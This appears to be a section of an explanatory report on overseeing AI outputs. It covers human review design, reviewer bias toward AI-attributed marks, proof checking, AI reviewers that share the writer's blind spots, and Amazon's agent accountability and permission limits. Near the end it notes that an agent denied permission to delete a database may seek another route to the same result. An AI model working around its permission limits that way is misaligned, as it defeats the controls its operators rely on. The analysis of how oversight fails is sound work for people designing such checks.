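Asking people to commit to an answer before they see the AI's is meant to keep their judgement independent. Mitchell and colleagues recommend it based on earlier research on over-reliance, and note that users may dislike systems that make them think harder. The results from the online raters offer some indirect support, since raters without AI help were right more often than raters with it on the items the models got wrong. In the medical image study with 51 participants, people who judged first became slightly more accurate after seeing the AI's output,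 but nobody saw the output from the start, so the study can't show that the order mattered.

The heart-sound experiment compared answering before seeing the AI's answer with answering after, and answering first did not help. A plausible reason is that an independent answer is useful only if a conflict with the AI's answer triggers some further step. If the same person resolves the conflict alone, they may just accept the AI's answer.

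An organisation could instead send a second person the items on which the reviewer and the model disagree. Suppose the model is wrong on 50 of 1,000 items, and a reviewer who can't see its answers disagrees with 30 of the wrong answers and 95 of the correct ones. The second person gets 125 items, and the model is wrong on 30 of them, or about one in four, compared with one in 20 of all the items. But the first reviewer has to do all the work that the AI was supposed to save, so the method suits decisions where a mistake would do serious harm, or a random sample of ordinary decisions.

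### Who reviews, and what they know about the source

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested whether it matters that reviewers know an AI produced the output. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. The page listed which of the five answers were right, so teachers could easily work out the fair mark. It was 8 for some teachers, which made the suggestion too harsh, and 2 for the others, which made it too generous. The researchers randomly attributed the suggestion to a colleague or to an AI.

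When the suggested mark was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from a colleague gave marks that were on average 1.4 points from the fair mark, compared with 1.6 points for teachers who thought it came from an AI. After adjustment for differences between teachers, the gap was 0.3 points, or 22%. When the suggested mark was too lenient, its supposed source made no clear difference.

The researchers suggest that teachers let a harsh mark stand because harshness made the AI seem competent. This explanation is shaky, because teachers rated the human marker as more able in both cases and gave their ratings after choosing their own marks. The effect seemed stronger among younger teachers and those confident with technology, so an employer should not assume that enthusiasts make the best reviewers.

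The source also mattered less than the suggestion itself. The harsh suggested mark of 5 was 3 points from the fair mark, and even teachers who thought a colleague had suggested it corrected only about half of that error on average. Hiding the source from reviewers might prevent some deference to AI, and a log could still record the source. But reviewers would not know which kinds of mistake to look for.

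Differences in reviewers' ability may matter more. In a study by Dobolyi and colleagues, nearly 4,000 people took a standard test of how well they recognise faces. Scores varied widely, and the highest scorers agreed most with six facial-recognition algorithms, according to CU Boulder Today's *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?* (2026). Dobolyi concludes that "you need to have a measure of how good a person is". The AI Act's requirement that two competent people confirm a face match would be stronger if competence meant passing such a test.

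However, the study measured people's agreement with the algorithms, not how many of the algorithms' errors they caught. The best recognisers may compare faces much as the algorithms do, so both could mistake the same lookalikes for one person. An agency choosing reviewers should therefore test them on matches that its own system got wrong.

### Machine-checked proofs and AI reviewers

Software can replace the reviewer entirely where someone can state exactly what a correct output is. In a machine-checked proof, a small program called a proof checker confirms every logical step of an argument that code meets its written specification, whether a person or an AI wrote the code and the proof. Unlike a test, the proof covers every possible input, and fatigue does not affect the checking.

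A proof can miss errors if the specification is incomplete. Checking the billing code against a specification that mentioned refunds would have revealed that the agent ignored them, but the same code would have passed if the specification had said only "total the charges". *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) therefore leaves the specification, accountability and the power to halt the system with people. Reviewing the specification is a better use of their time because it can be much shorter than the code, but people can miss errors in specifications too.

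Most of what an AI scribe writes can't be checked against a specification. Software can't prove, for example, that the patient complained of ankle pain. It can and should still reject an impossible date or a dose above the safe maximum, because that leaves fewer errors for the doctor to catch.

For outputs like these, the automated alternative is a second AI. Ghanem shows why it may add less than it seems to. Suppose an AI writes code for 800 easy tasks and 200 hard ones, with a flaw in 2% of the easy programs and 42% of the hard ones. That makes 16 flaws in easy programs and 84 in hard ones. An AI reviewer misses 10% of flaws in easy programs and 60% in hard ones. If someone planted flaws evenly across all the tasks, the reviewer would miss 20% of them. But because most of the first AI's flaws are in hard programs, the reviewer misses 52 of the 100.

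Ghanem divides the miss rate on the writer's own flaws by the miss rate on independently planted ones, which here gives 52/20, or 2.6. A ratio of 1 would mean that the writer and reviewer fail independently. The ratio may be high for models that share training data, and Ghanem cites research in which models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. People with similar training also make similar mistakes, as a classic experiment with 27 independently written programs showed, so the ratio would be worth measuring for human reviewers too.

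Automated reviewers do well when they can test whether a suspected error is real. In the 2025 final of a US government contest, AI systems working without human help found 54 (86%) of the 63 flaws that the organisers had planted in software. A program can often confirm such a flaw by making the software crash.

No such test exists for research proposals. *SoundnessBench* (2026) compares AI and expert judgements of proposals. With a standard prompt, Llama-3.3-70B, an older open model, accepted every sound proposal and about 95% of the unsound ones. With a stricter prompt, it rejected 56% of the unsound proposals, but also 26% of the sound ones. The stricter prompt raised its breakdown point, calculated with Feng and colleagues' formula, from 0.51, barely better than no filter, to 0.63.

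These figures come from one older model and are weak evidence of how well AI checks arithmetic or code. But they show that the wording of a prompt can greatly change an AI reviewer's pass rates, so an organisation should measure both rates again whenever it changes the prompt or the model.

### Accountability without approval

Some companies want to drop routine approval even where no reliable automated check exists. Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, argues that people asked to approve an agent's actions repeatedly start well but soon do a poor job, according to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*. He compares them to nurses who respond to every alarm on their first day and, after weeks of false alarms, miss a real emergency.

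Amazon's alternative is "accountability end to end". Each agent has its own identity, and the logs record which person it acted for. If the agent causes an outage, the person who deployed it is responsible, even if nobody approved the step that went wrong.

This improves attribution, because recording that an agent acted for Eric is more accurate than recording that Eric acted. But the record doesn't prevent errors, and Green's complaint about blame applies here too. Someone who deploys an agent and can't follow its actions lacks both the knowledge and the control that Sterz and colleagues consider necessary for responsibility. The arrangement is fairer if the person can decide what the agent may do and has time to test it first.

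Amazon also has a commercial interest in the argument. Platformer's *The CEO of AWS on why Amazon is hiring 11,000 interns* mentions that it sells an AI recruiter that interviews candidates with no human in the loop. But Amazon has not given up on human review. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* describes internal documents that linked a series of incidents to AI-assisted code changes. Amazon said that only one incident had directly involved AI tools, and that in this case an engineer had followed bad advice that an agent took from an outdated internal wiki. It still added reviews by senior engineers for AI-assisted changes. This doesn't contradict Brandwine, who objects to constant approval of small steps, but it suggests that Amazon still trusts an expert's review of a finished change.

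The more useful part of Amazon's approach may be its limits on what agents can do. Fixed rules prohibit destructive actions, each agent has a maximum set of permissions, and the software narrows these further for each task. These limits don't depend on anyone paying attention, but an agent that lacks permission to delete a database may look for another way to get the same result. A simple limit for records would be to let agents add entries but not overwrite them. An agent could still add a false entry, but the original would remain for whoever finds the mistake.
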